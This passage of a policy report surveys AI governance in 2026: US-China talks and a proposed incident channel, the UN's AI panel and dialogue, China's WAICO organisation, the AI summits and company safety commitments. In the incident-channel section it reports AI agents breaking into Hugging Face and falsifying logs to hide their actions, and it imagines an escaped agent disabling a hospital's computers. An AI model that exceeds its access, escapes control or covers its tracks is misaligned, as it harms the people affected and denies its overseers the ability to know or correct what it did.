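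Guo also called the dialogue integral to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", the phrase the presidents had adopted in May, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He was answering a reporter who asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, and he said the United Nations should remain the main channel. China could therefore use the bilateral talks without accepting them as a replacement for wider ones.

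At the summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, CBS News reported. The report does not connect the memorandum to AI, although officers might need it after an accident involving a military AI system.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, in southern China, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. This time the two governments gave quite different accounts of the meeting.

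Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting, contains one sentence on AI. In it, Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The only agreement the article reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* reports that a longer Chinese account also described Trump as welcoming cooperation on "super intelligence". The White House had not issued its own account when the Outlook India article appeared.

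The Americans made bigger claims a day later. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He counted this among the trip's main achievements. But VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement.

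Bessent also described the agreement in two ways during the same interview. First he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later he said that no *major* military operation should start without a human being involved. Unlike the first version, the second would allow a drone to choose its own target, provided that a person had ordered the operation.

Even the stricter version depends on what "involved" means. An officer who approves a list of 200 targets in two minutes is involved, but may only be endorsing the machine's choices. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone clearly defined which decisions must stay with humans. He thought nobody had yet worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or escalates a war.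 Jiang's proposed shared definition of human control would address part of this problem, but neither government has said it is working on one.

Trump said at the White House on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", because the technology might be "too super". He gave no details about what the guardrails would contain, when they would take effect or how they would apply in each country, according to KDLG's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), an American public radio report.

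This was a change for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China overtake the United States. It is hard to tell how much his view has changed. He had already discussed guardrails in Beijing in May, but in September he was reluctant to add any. At the APEC summit, within two days of his announcement, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These positions are compatible if he objects to rules that many countries write together but not to a deal between two, or if "guardrails" meant little more than further talks.

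Trump and Xi also met in Shenzhen with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. The three agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

### The two accounts side by side

The table compares the main points from 2026. A point has firm support only if both governments put it in writing.

| Point | American account | Chinese account | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China–US AI Dialogue | Both governments' written accounts |
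| Subject of the talks (September) | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits | Both governments' written accounts |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed | Both governments' written accounts |
| Next session (September) | By November | In November | Both governments' written accounts |
| Preventing misuse of AI (September) | No matching statement reported | Agreed | Wang Yi's word |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Agreed | Xi said AI must stay under human control, with no mention of the military | Bessent's word |
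| Joint guardrails (November) | Agreed | Xi called for more coordination on safety risks | Trump's word |
| Cooperation on "super intelligence" (November) | Trump said Xi liked the term | Trump welcomed the cooperation | Each side's word about the other |

Bessent's account of the military point could still be accurate even though China did not mention it. Governments often leave things out of their summaries, and Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough to include weapons. But if China later deployed a weapon that selected its own targets, the United States would have no Chinese text to cite in objection.

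### How an incident channel would have to work

If an AI agent being tested by an American company escaped onto the internet and shut down the computers of a hospital in Chengdu, it would look to Chinese officials like an attack from American servers. With a working channel, Washington could quickly explain that this was an accident and help Chinese engineers stop the agent. Berkowitz wrote that some people have compared such a channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Setting up a telephone line is the easy part, but a useful warning would also depend on several other things.

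The American government would first have to know what had happened. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each country would need domestic rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Even a company willing to report an incident may not know that it is responsible. In July 2026, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. OpenAI's later technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not work out that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, a week after it ended.

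The two governments would then need a shared threshold for which incidents they must report to each other. The experts who spoke to VOA suggested different ones. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital. Triolo's trigger would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, while Chan's might not have. A low threshold produces many warnings, which officials may start to ignore, while a high one may mean that the first message comes after the damage is done.

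Neither threshold would necessarily help other countries. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals. A rule limited to incidents in the United States or China would not have required a warning about that breach, and Australia would not have been connected to the line to receive one.

The channel would also need engineers who can judge whether a log file is alarming and quickly alert national leaders. Triolo said the channel would probably require dedicated technical staff, who could work in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Sisson, Chan's colleague at Brookings, argued that a warning should quickly reach both presidents if an incident affected nuclear command systems or infrastructure of similar importance.

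Protecting sensitive information may be the hardest problem. To stop an escaped agent, Chinese engineers might need to know how it works and which software flaws it exploits. Those details could also help China build a better agent or attack American systems with the same flaws. Companies in either country might report less to their own government if they thought the other government would see their reports. Triolo thought a channel could stay useful when tensions were high, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected such information.

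A warning would also have to be believable. A government could call a deliberate attack an accident, and the channel as announced gives the other side no way to check. Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel seems much better suited to accidents, because a government has a reason to report a mistake by one of its companies but very little reason to report its own attack.

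Little of this is settled. According to Berkowitz, it was unclear in September which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent later said that each country should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. As of 17 November, however, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government has announced a joint rule on reporting by companies or on protecting the information the other side sends. Bessent's wording also leaves it unclear whether China would have to warn anyone if criminals in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it against an American power company. China might not even know about the attack.

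### The November session and the Miami summit

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As far as published accounts show, the dialogue session did not take place alongside the presidents' meeting. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date and were still working out the agenda and participants.

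It is unclear whether the session took place that day, and no result is known. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) still described the session as due that month. It proposed that the two countries use the session to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Outside experts did not expect much. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. Each government would learn something even from that. For example, if Chinese officials described an incident that American officials had never heard of, the Americans would learn that it had happened and that China was willing to talk about it.

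Trump and Xi are likely to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The American government made new technologies one of its three themes when it took over the G20 presidency, so AI would fit the programme, but it is unclear whether AI has its own place on the leaders' agenda. The summit would be an obvious occasion to explain the joint guardrails, but Trump has not promised to do so or set a date for negotiating them.

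### How far this is from a treaty

No agreement or statement on record limits how either country develops AI. The 2024 nuclear understanding and the military one that Bessent described are about who makes a decision, and a laboratory could build ASI without violating either. Wang's promise to prevent misuse is about what people do with AI once they have it. Abiri's suggestion is more demanding than anything the governments have announced, but it would set conditions for releasing a system and would not stop a company from training it. The MIRI draft instead starts with a ban on training above a certain size.

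The two governments also haven't agreed on any way to verify compliance. Under the incident channel, each would report its own side's failures, and the other would have to trust it. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would instead go into data centres. The existing commitments are not legally binding, because they appear in fact sheets, summaries and interviews, not in a treaty.

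The 2024 statement would belong to the first stage of the gradual route that Scher and colleagues sketched, and the incident channel to the second. The two countries have not agreed to track chips together, announce major training runs or test verification methods.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that September's limited results could already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Sisson thinks a modest agreement could become a foundation for later ones. The events of 2026 partly support both views. The list of subjects grew from a promised dialogue in May to an incident channel in September, and then to military decisions and guardrails in November. But the newest items are the vaguest, and there is no public sign that the governments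 have worked out the details of the older ones.

Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" in September, saying that others wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". His joint guardrails could in principle come to include a brake, but on the day he announced them, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead and that the understanding on military AI would not affect the competition.

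## What does the United Nations do about AI, and how do Washington and Beijing view it?

The United Nations studies AI, hosts discussions about it and helps poorer countries use it, but does not regulate it. Most of this work comes from the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. Its resolutions on AI are recommendations that governments can legally ignore. China says global AI governance should happen mainly through the UN, while the United States considers even the UN's new scientific panel on AI an overreach.

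### The resolutions of 2024 and UNESCO's Recommendation

The two governments were much closer in 2024. On 21 March that year the General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, which the United States led and China co-sponsored. It encourages states to make AI "safe, secure and trustworthy" and calls on them not to use systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a second resolution, which China led and the United States co-sponsored. It deals with capacity-building, the UN's term for giving countries the equipment, training and expertise to use a technology themselves. No state asked for a vote on either resolution, and neither covers military AI.

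The United States and China gave up little by supporting each other's AI resolutions, since neither text obliged them to do anything. The American resolution was mostly about safeguards, while the Chinese one was mostly about access. The Chinese text also supported a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which Beijing can cite against American export controls.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had already gone into more detail in its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The Recommendation rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and it advises against handing life-and-death decisions to machines. UNESCO also helps governments assess how ready they are to apply it. The Recommendation is not binding and sets no limit on how capable AI systems may become. China supported it. The United States was outside UNESCO at the time,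 rejoined in 2023, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In the Compact, governments decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says the idea for the panel came from an advisory body to UN Secretary-General António Guterres.

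Governments then took eleven months to settle the details. The UN General Assembly adopted the four-page resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) on 26 August 2025, again without a vote.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so the panel can include at most two Americans and two Chinese nationals. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and UN employees cannot serve.

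Each year the panel must produce a summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, it could report that models above a certain size had shown a dangerous ability, but it could not recommend that governments ban them. It can also add shorter briefs on particular themes. Its reports analyse existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to test models, demand information from companies or enter a data centre.

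The wording resembles the working rule of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports have informed climate negotiations since 1990. But governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown the findings. The AI resolution includes no such step, so the panel can work faster and more independently, but neither Washington nor Beijing has to accept its findings.

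The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners take part. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules, but two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards. The co-chairs of the second meeting, in May 2027, will also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that starts in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly can decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

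Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. They must operate largely within the UN's existing resources, with voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations.

### The vote on the panel's members

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 people Guterres had recommended for its artificial intelligence panel. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank.

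The vote isolated the United States from its usual allies. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the European Union and other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. The United Kingdom asked the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for weighing evidence and handling disagreements. China urged them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

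This complaint does not fit the resolution well. The panel cannot recommend policies, let alone regulate, and the Trump administration had not asked for a vote when the Assembly created it six months earlier. The complaint makes more sense as a worry about where the process could lead. The "common understandings" due in 2027 might become the basis for later rules, and the United States has one of the Assembly's 193 votes even though many of the leading developers are American.

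### What the panel and the Geneva meeting produced

The panel chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also chairs the separate International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as its co-chairs. Its members took three months to write a preliminary report, which they released about a week before the first Dialogue. They warned that safeguards were not keeping up with what AI systems could do, and that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

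The second warning is similar to Scher and colleagues' case for stopping before decisive evidence arrives. But it does not by itself support a halt, because someone who opposes a halt could accept the warning and ask for better testing or faster incident reporting instead. The panel's mandate prevents it from choosing among these responses.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The organisers received over 1,500 written submissions before it opened. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN press release carried by EIN Presswire, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that many governments would first ask what a treaty offered them in chips, training and services.

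Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that the meeting had called for an inclusive and collaborative system of global governance (*Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026). That describes the mood of the speeches, but the only outcome document the resolution provides for is the co-chairs' summary, which does not commit governments to any action.

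The speeches also showed little common ground. In *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, three legal scholars compared the national statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law. Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Many speakers called for some coordination of rules, but the scholars found very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace and security. Access to the technology came up most consistently, and the scholars thought the Dialogue could deliver commitments on it.

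Guterres asked governments and companies for a pledge on child safety. He also pointed out a weakness in the Dialogue's mandate, which covers only civilian AI even though armies use the same models and chips. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, a co-chair of the Dialogue, called the risks "very real" but said governments should not "stop the innovation" (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*), whereas a treaty like the MIRI draft would deliberately stop some of it.

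After the Dialogue, the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, launched an AI for Good Global Commission. Its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from the American companies Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. The commission's job is to widen access and build trust, and Stokel-Walker describes its mandate as practical rather than regulatory.

The Security Council has more power than any of these bodies because its decisions can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, told the Council that AI could put everyone at risk, the Associated Press reported. The next day, Trump and Xi agreed on their own dialogue and incident channel.

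### China's programme

In October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that China wrote alone. Its principles are that people should always keep control of AI, that developing countries should have a greater say, and that states should discuss an international institution to govern AI within the UN. China also used it to oppose exclusive blocs and technological barriers, a fairly clear reference to American export controls.

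China released a longer document at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as a possible "international public good" that also brings unprecedented risks. Its proposals cover computing infrastructure, open-source development, technical standards and safety testing, and it supports the UN's panel and Dialogue. China did not propose a limit on AI capability or the size of training runs in either document.

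China also wanted a permanent organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Russian news agency RIA Novosti listed Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kenya, Kazakhstan and Serbia among the founding signatories. The United States, Japan, South Korea, India and the members of the European Union were not among them. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 signatories.

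It is less clear whether WAICO legally exists yet. The agreement is a treaty that needs three ratifications to enter into force, and only two consents are known. China's legislature approved it on 6 November. Three days later, Xinhua reported, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to do so and would keep working to get the organisation running. The Russian government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the state broadcaster Vesti.

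Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reported that WAICO's founding treaty would enter into force on 26 November. But it gave the same date for the Russian government's decree, so it may have confused the two. WAICO has a signed founding treaty and a headquarters city, but the treaty's entry into force is unconfirmed.

### What WAICO can do

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, went through the agreement article by article. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Its tasks are to:

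- match countries that need AI products and services with countries that supply them
- help members build up their own skills and infrastructure
- coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards
- encourage scientific cooperation and open-source development
- work with the UN and other international organisations

None of these tasks involves inspecting data centres, approving training runs or setting any caps. WAICO would therefore be a treaty-based body with fairly light duties for its members. The clearest duty is to pay an annual contribution. WAICO may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if its members approve and the money does not distort its purposes. A member can leave with a year's notice.

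A council of all members, supported by a secretariat, would make the decisions. Two-thirds of the members must be present for it to meet, and it must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 29 members, a meeting would need at least 20 of them, and if exactly 20 attended and all voted, 14 votes would carry a decision. (Magliveras puts the number at 13, which is just short of two-thirds of 20.) China would have no veto under these rules, but as host and founder it will probably have far more influence than its single vote gives it.

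Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually produce binding principles, because the UN's efforts on AI cannot lead to binding law and nobody there is discussing a treaty. Binding principles would go far beyond the tasks listed in the agreement. He also sees a risk that too few states will ratify the agreement. With only three members, WAICO would be little more than a small club, despite its formal status as an international organisation.

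Guterres attended WAICO's launch and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) from KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster. He added that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as independent but faithful to the purposes of the UN Charter. China has built an organisation outside the UN while saying that the UN should lead. The two can be compatible if WAICO mainly delivers training and technology, but would be less so if it began writing rules that the UN had not agreed.

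### The American position

The Trump administration objects to international bodies having authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by such bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The February 2026 statement on the panel also cited sovereignty. At the APEC summit in November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

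At the same summit he was promoting joint guardrails with Xi. The administration seems to think the United States may accept commitments on AI if it negotiates them directly with a country it considers important, and if other states cannot later change them by majority vote. This is an inference from its conduct, since no official has stated the position in those terms. That position would explain why the United States voted against a panel that only writes reports and then agreed to warn China about serious incidents.

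China has a practical reason to prefer the General Assembly, where developing countries form a large majority and many share its emphasis on access to technology. The United States has its own reason to prefer bilateral negotiation, where it can use its lead in chips and models as leverage and cannot be outvoted.

### Would a treaty suit Washington?

A treaty between two governments would match Washington's preferred way of negotiating. But the administration would find the terms of the MIRI draft much harder to accept, because they would give Chinese inspectors a say over American companies' training runs. This looks a lot like the central control that Kratsios rejected.

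The main difference is that the United States would have a veto on the draft's Executive Council. It has none in the UN General Assembly, where it lost the vote 117 to 2. The veto might be enough to resolve the administration's concern about sovereignty. The administration would probably object more strongly to the companion draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which would give the United States no veto over inspections.

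### Would it suit Beijing?

China has almost the opposite difficulty, because it has told developing countries that every state should have a voice in governing AI and has invited them into an organisation where each has one vote. Under the MIRI draft, China would share control with the United States, and neither Brazil nor Indonesia would have a guaranteed seat on the Council. China's partners could fairly object that this contradicts its stated principles.

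The draft's rules on chips would add to the problem. One of WAICO's purposes is an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for developing AI. If Kenya stayed outside the superintelligence treaty, China would normally have to refuse to sell it AI chips, even though both had signed the WAICO agreement. That purpose is probably too general for the refusal to break a specific promise, so the two treaties might not strictly conflict, but their aims would. Their aims would also conflict over open-source development of the most advanced models, since WAICO is supposed to encourage open-source work.

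China still has some room to manoeuvre. It already negotiates with Washington while insisting that the UN remains the main channel, and WAICO shows that it will act outside the UN when that is useful. It could present a bilateral treaty as a first step and invite other states to help shape the next one. It could also cite two remarks that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, made in Geneva. Asked how the UN could give developing countries real power over AI's rules, she said that agreement among all 193 members was "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker reported. While calling for the protection of children, she also said that countries need not wait for a global framework before acting, according to Donmez. She was not proposing a treaty between two powers, but her reasoning could apply to one.

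### What could a treaty take from these bodies?

The table sets some of the MIRI draft's main functions beside the nearest thing in the mandates of the UN bodies and WAICO.

| Function in the MIRI draft | Nearest existing provision | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Judging how dangerous AI has become | The UN panel's annual report | Its own tests, access to company data, any view of military AI |
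| Limiting the size of training runs | None | |
| Inspecting data centres | None | |
| Hearing from other member states | The UN Dialogue, for up to two days a year | Power to decide anything |
| Spreading common rules | WAICO's work on coordinating rules and standards | American membership and a duty to adopt the rules |

The panel is the most promising of these. The two governments would need some shared view of the danger before they agreed to stop, and each would suspect the other's experts of slanting the evidence. A report by 40 people from many countries might be easier for both to accept. Much later, the panel could also record whether experts agreed that alignment methods work on ASI. Scher and colleagues would want that agreement before anyone relaxed the limits.

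But an annual report would be too slow for much of the treaty's work, such as emergency changes to a threshold. If a laboratory discovered in March how to train a powerful model with a tenth of the usual computation, the panel might not assess the discovery until its next summary report, and then only from published research. A thematic brief could come sooner, but it could include secret results only if someone chose to share them.

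The panel also faces political obstacles. The United States opposed its creation in its present form, so it might dismiss an unwelcome finding as the work of a body it never accepted. China wants the panel to concentrate on capacity-building. Song Haitao, one of the panel's Chinese members, told the Geneva meeting that developing countries lacked the means to assess and audit AI systems, and that open-source AI offered them a path suited to local needs, Xinhua reported. These are reasonable subjects, but they would leave the panel less time for loss of control.

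The two governments could avoid some of these problems by jointly asking the panel for a brief on superintelligence, or by appointing their own group of scientists to examine the panel's findings. The resolution lets the panel choose its themes and consult outside experts, so a brief would need no new mandate. Giving the panel a permanent role would be riskier, because its current members serve until February 2029 and the Assembly could decide the future of its mandate before then, while the halt proposed in the MIRI draft might last for decades.

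## What have the AI summits and safety institutes produced?

Outside the UN, governments have discussed the most advanced AI mainly at a series of summits that Britain began in 2023. The summits have led to declarations, a list of company promises, a network of government testing bodies and an international scientific report. None is legally binding. The United States and China both signed the main declaration at only two of the four summits.

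| Summit | Main text | United States | China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Dangers of frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement | Signed | Did not sign | Severe risks, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed | Access, work and sustainability |
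| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration | Signed | Signed | Access, adoption and growth |

### From catastrophic harm to economic growth

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) also mentions "unintended issues of control". The signatories promised only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write their own national policies, which could differ. Still, no later summit text signed by both the United States and China is as direct about catastrophe.

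Six months later in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific, naming two abilities that could make a model a severe risk: helping non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the United States for every Seoul text and China for none. China did not rule out taking part in future, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy.

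The plan to set thresholds was the closest that governments at the summits have come to limiting AI. But the thresholds, if finished, would only have marked levels of danger, and the ministers had not promised to make anyone stop at them. The later Paris statement set no thresholds. Its five themes were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance, as Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reported. Fifty-eight countries signed the statement, including China.

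The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, for partly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The British government complained that the statement said too little about national security and about how global governance would work in practice.

The New Delhi summit shifted attention further away from AI's dangers. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its signatories wanted cheaper access to computing, wider adoption of AI, better training for workers and more energy-efficient systems. They recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" on security. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that the declaration included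 no concrete commitments.

Investment got more attention. The headline of Nolan (2026), *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the summit's investment boost at $200 billion. TIME thought the summit was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for India as a diplomatic meeting. It also found China "all but absent", so Beijing's signature on the declaration is little evidence of how much its officials engaged with the other participants.

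The change probably happened partly because the list of endorsers grew, from 28 countries at Bletchley to 89 for New Delhi. Many of the newcomers have no frontier developer to regulate but want computing power and training. The Trump administration's dislike of safety rules also seems to have contributed. But the declarations may exaggerate the change, because governments had by then moved much of their safety work to specialised institutes.

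Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its two priorities are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Safety is therefore back on the programme, although using AI safely is a different subject from whether to build a system. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of carrying out the Swiss plans, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

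### What companies promised at Seoul

The most demanding promise in the series came from companies. On 21 May 2024, 16 AI developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the text of which is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
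- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit

Each company promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep a risk below its threshold. This promise covers development as well as release, which none of the governments' declarations does. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them. One company could keep the promise by stopping when a model can help a biology graduate make a pathogen, and another by stopping only when a model can design a new pathogen by itself.

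Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to join the Seoul commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, wrote that the organisers had approached other Chinese firms and that their absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made separate safety promises through a Chinese industry alliance. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025). That brought the total to 20, which does not include DeepSeek or Alibaba.

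### Did the companies comply?

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check, and many companies did not keep it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* found in November 2025 that eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, listed only six companies without a framework in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and treated IBM separately because IBM had summarised its existing rules. Zhipu still had no framework in June 2026, two years after signing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

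The existing frameworks leave companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, so an outsider could hardly tell whether a company had broken its commitments.

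A low score is partly to be expected in a young field, and a company may behave better than its documents require. But a company could have scored 54% by adopting the best practice already found among its competitors on every criterion.

Finding out whether companies follow their frameworks is harder still. Because outsiders often cannot tell, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposed that outside reviewers check compliance. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commission such reviews.

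The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous level. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns on AI risk and gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so its grades partly reflect its own views. The finding about weakened pledges is easier to verify because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

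Anthropic and OpenAI have also said they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Future of Life Institute points out that this would apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under identical terms that others could verify, and that no company agreed to go first. The companies' position suggests that voluntary restraint is weak, but it also supports the case for a treaty, because governments could impose the same rule on every competitor at once.

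### The network of safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. At the Seoul summit, the ten countries and the EU that signed the leaders' declaration said they aimed to link these institutes in a network. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU.

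The British and American institutes, and the international group they belong to, have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

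The network's main product so far is a series of joint tests. For the first, in late 2024, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in how teams set up a test could affect the results.

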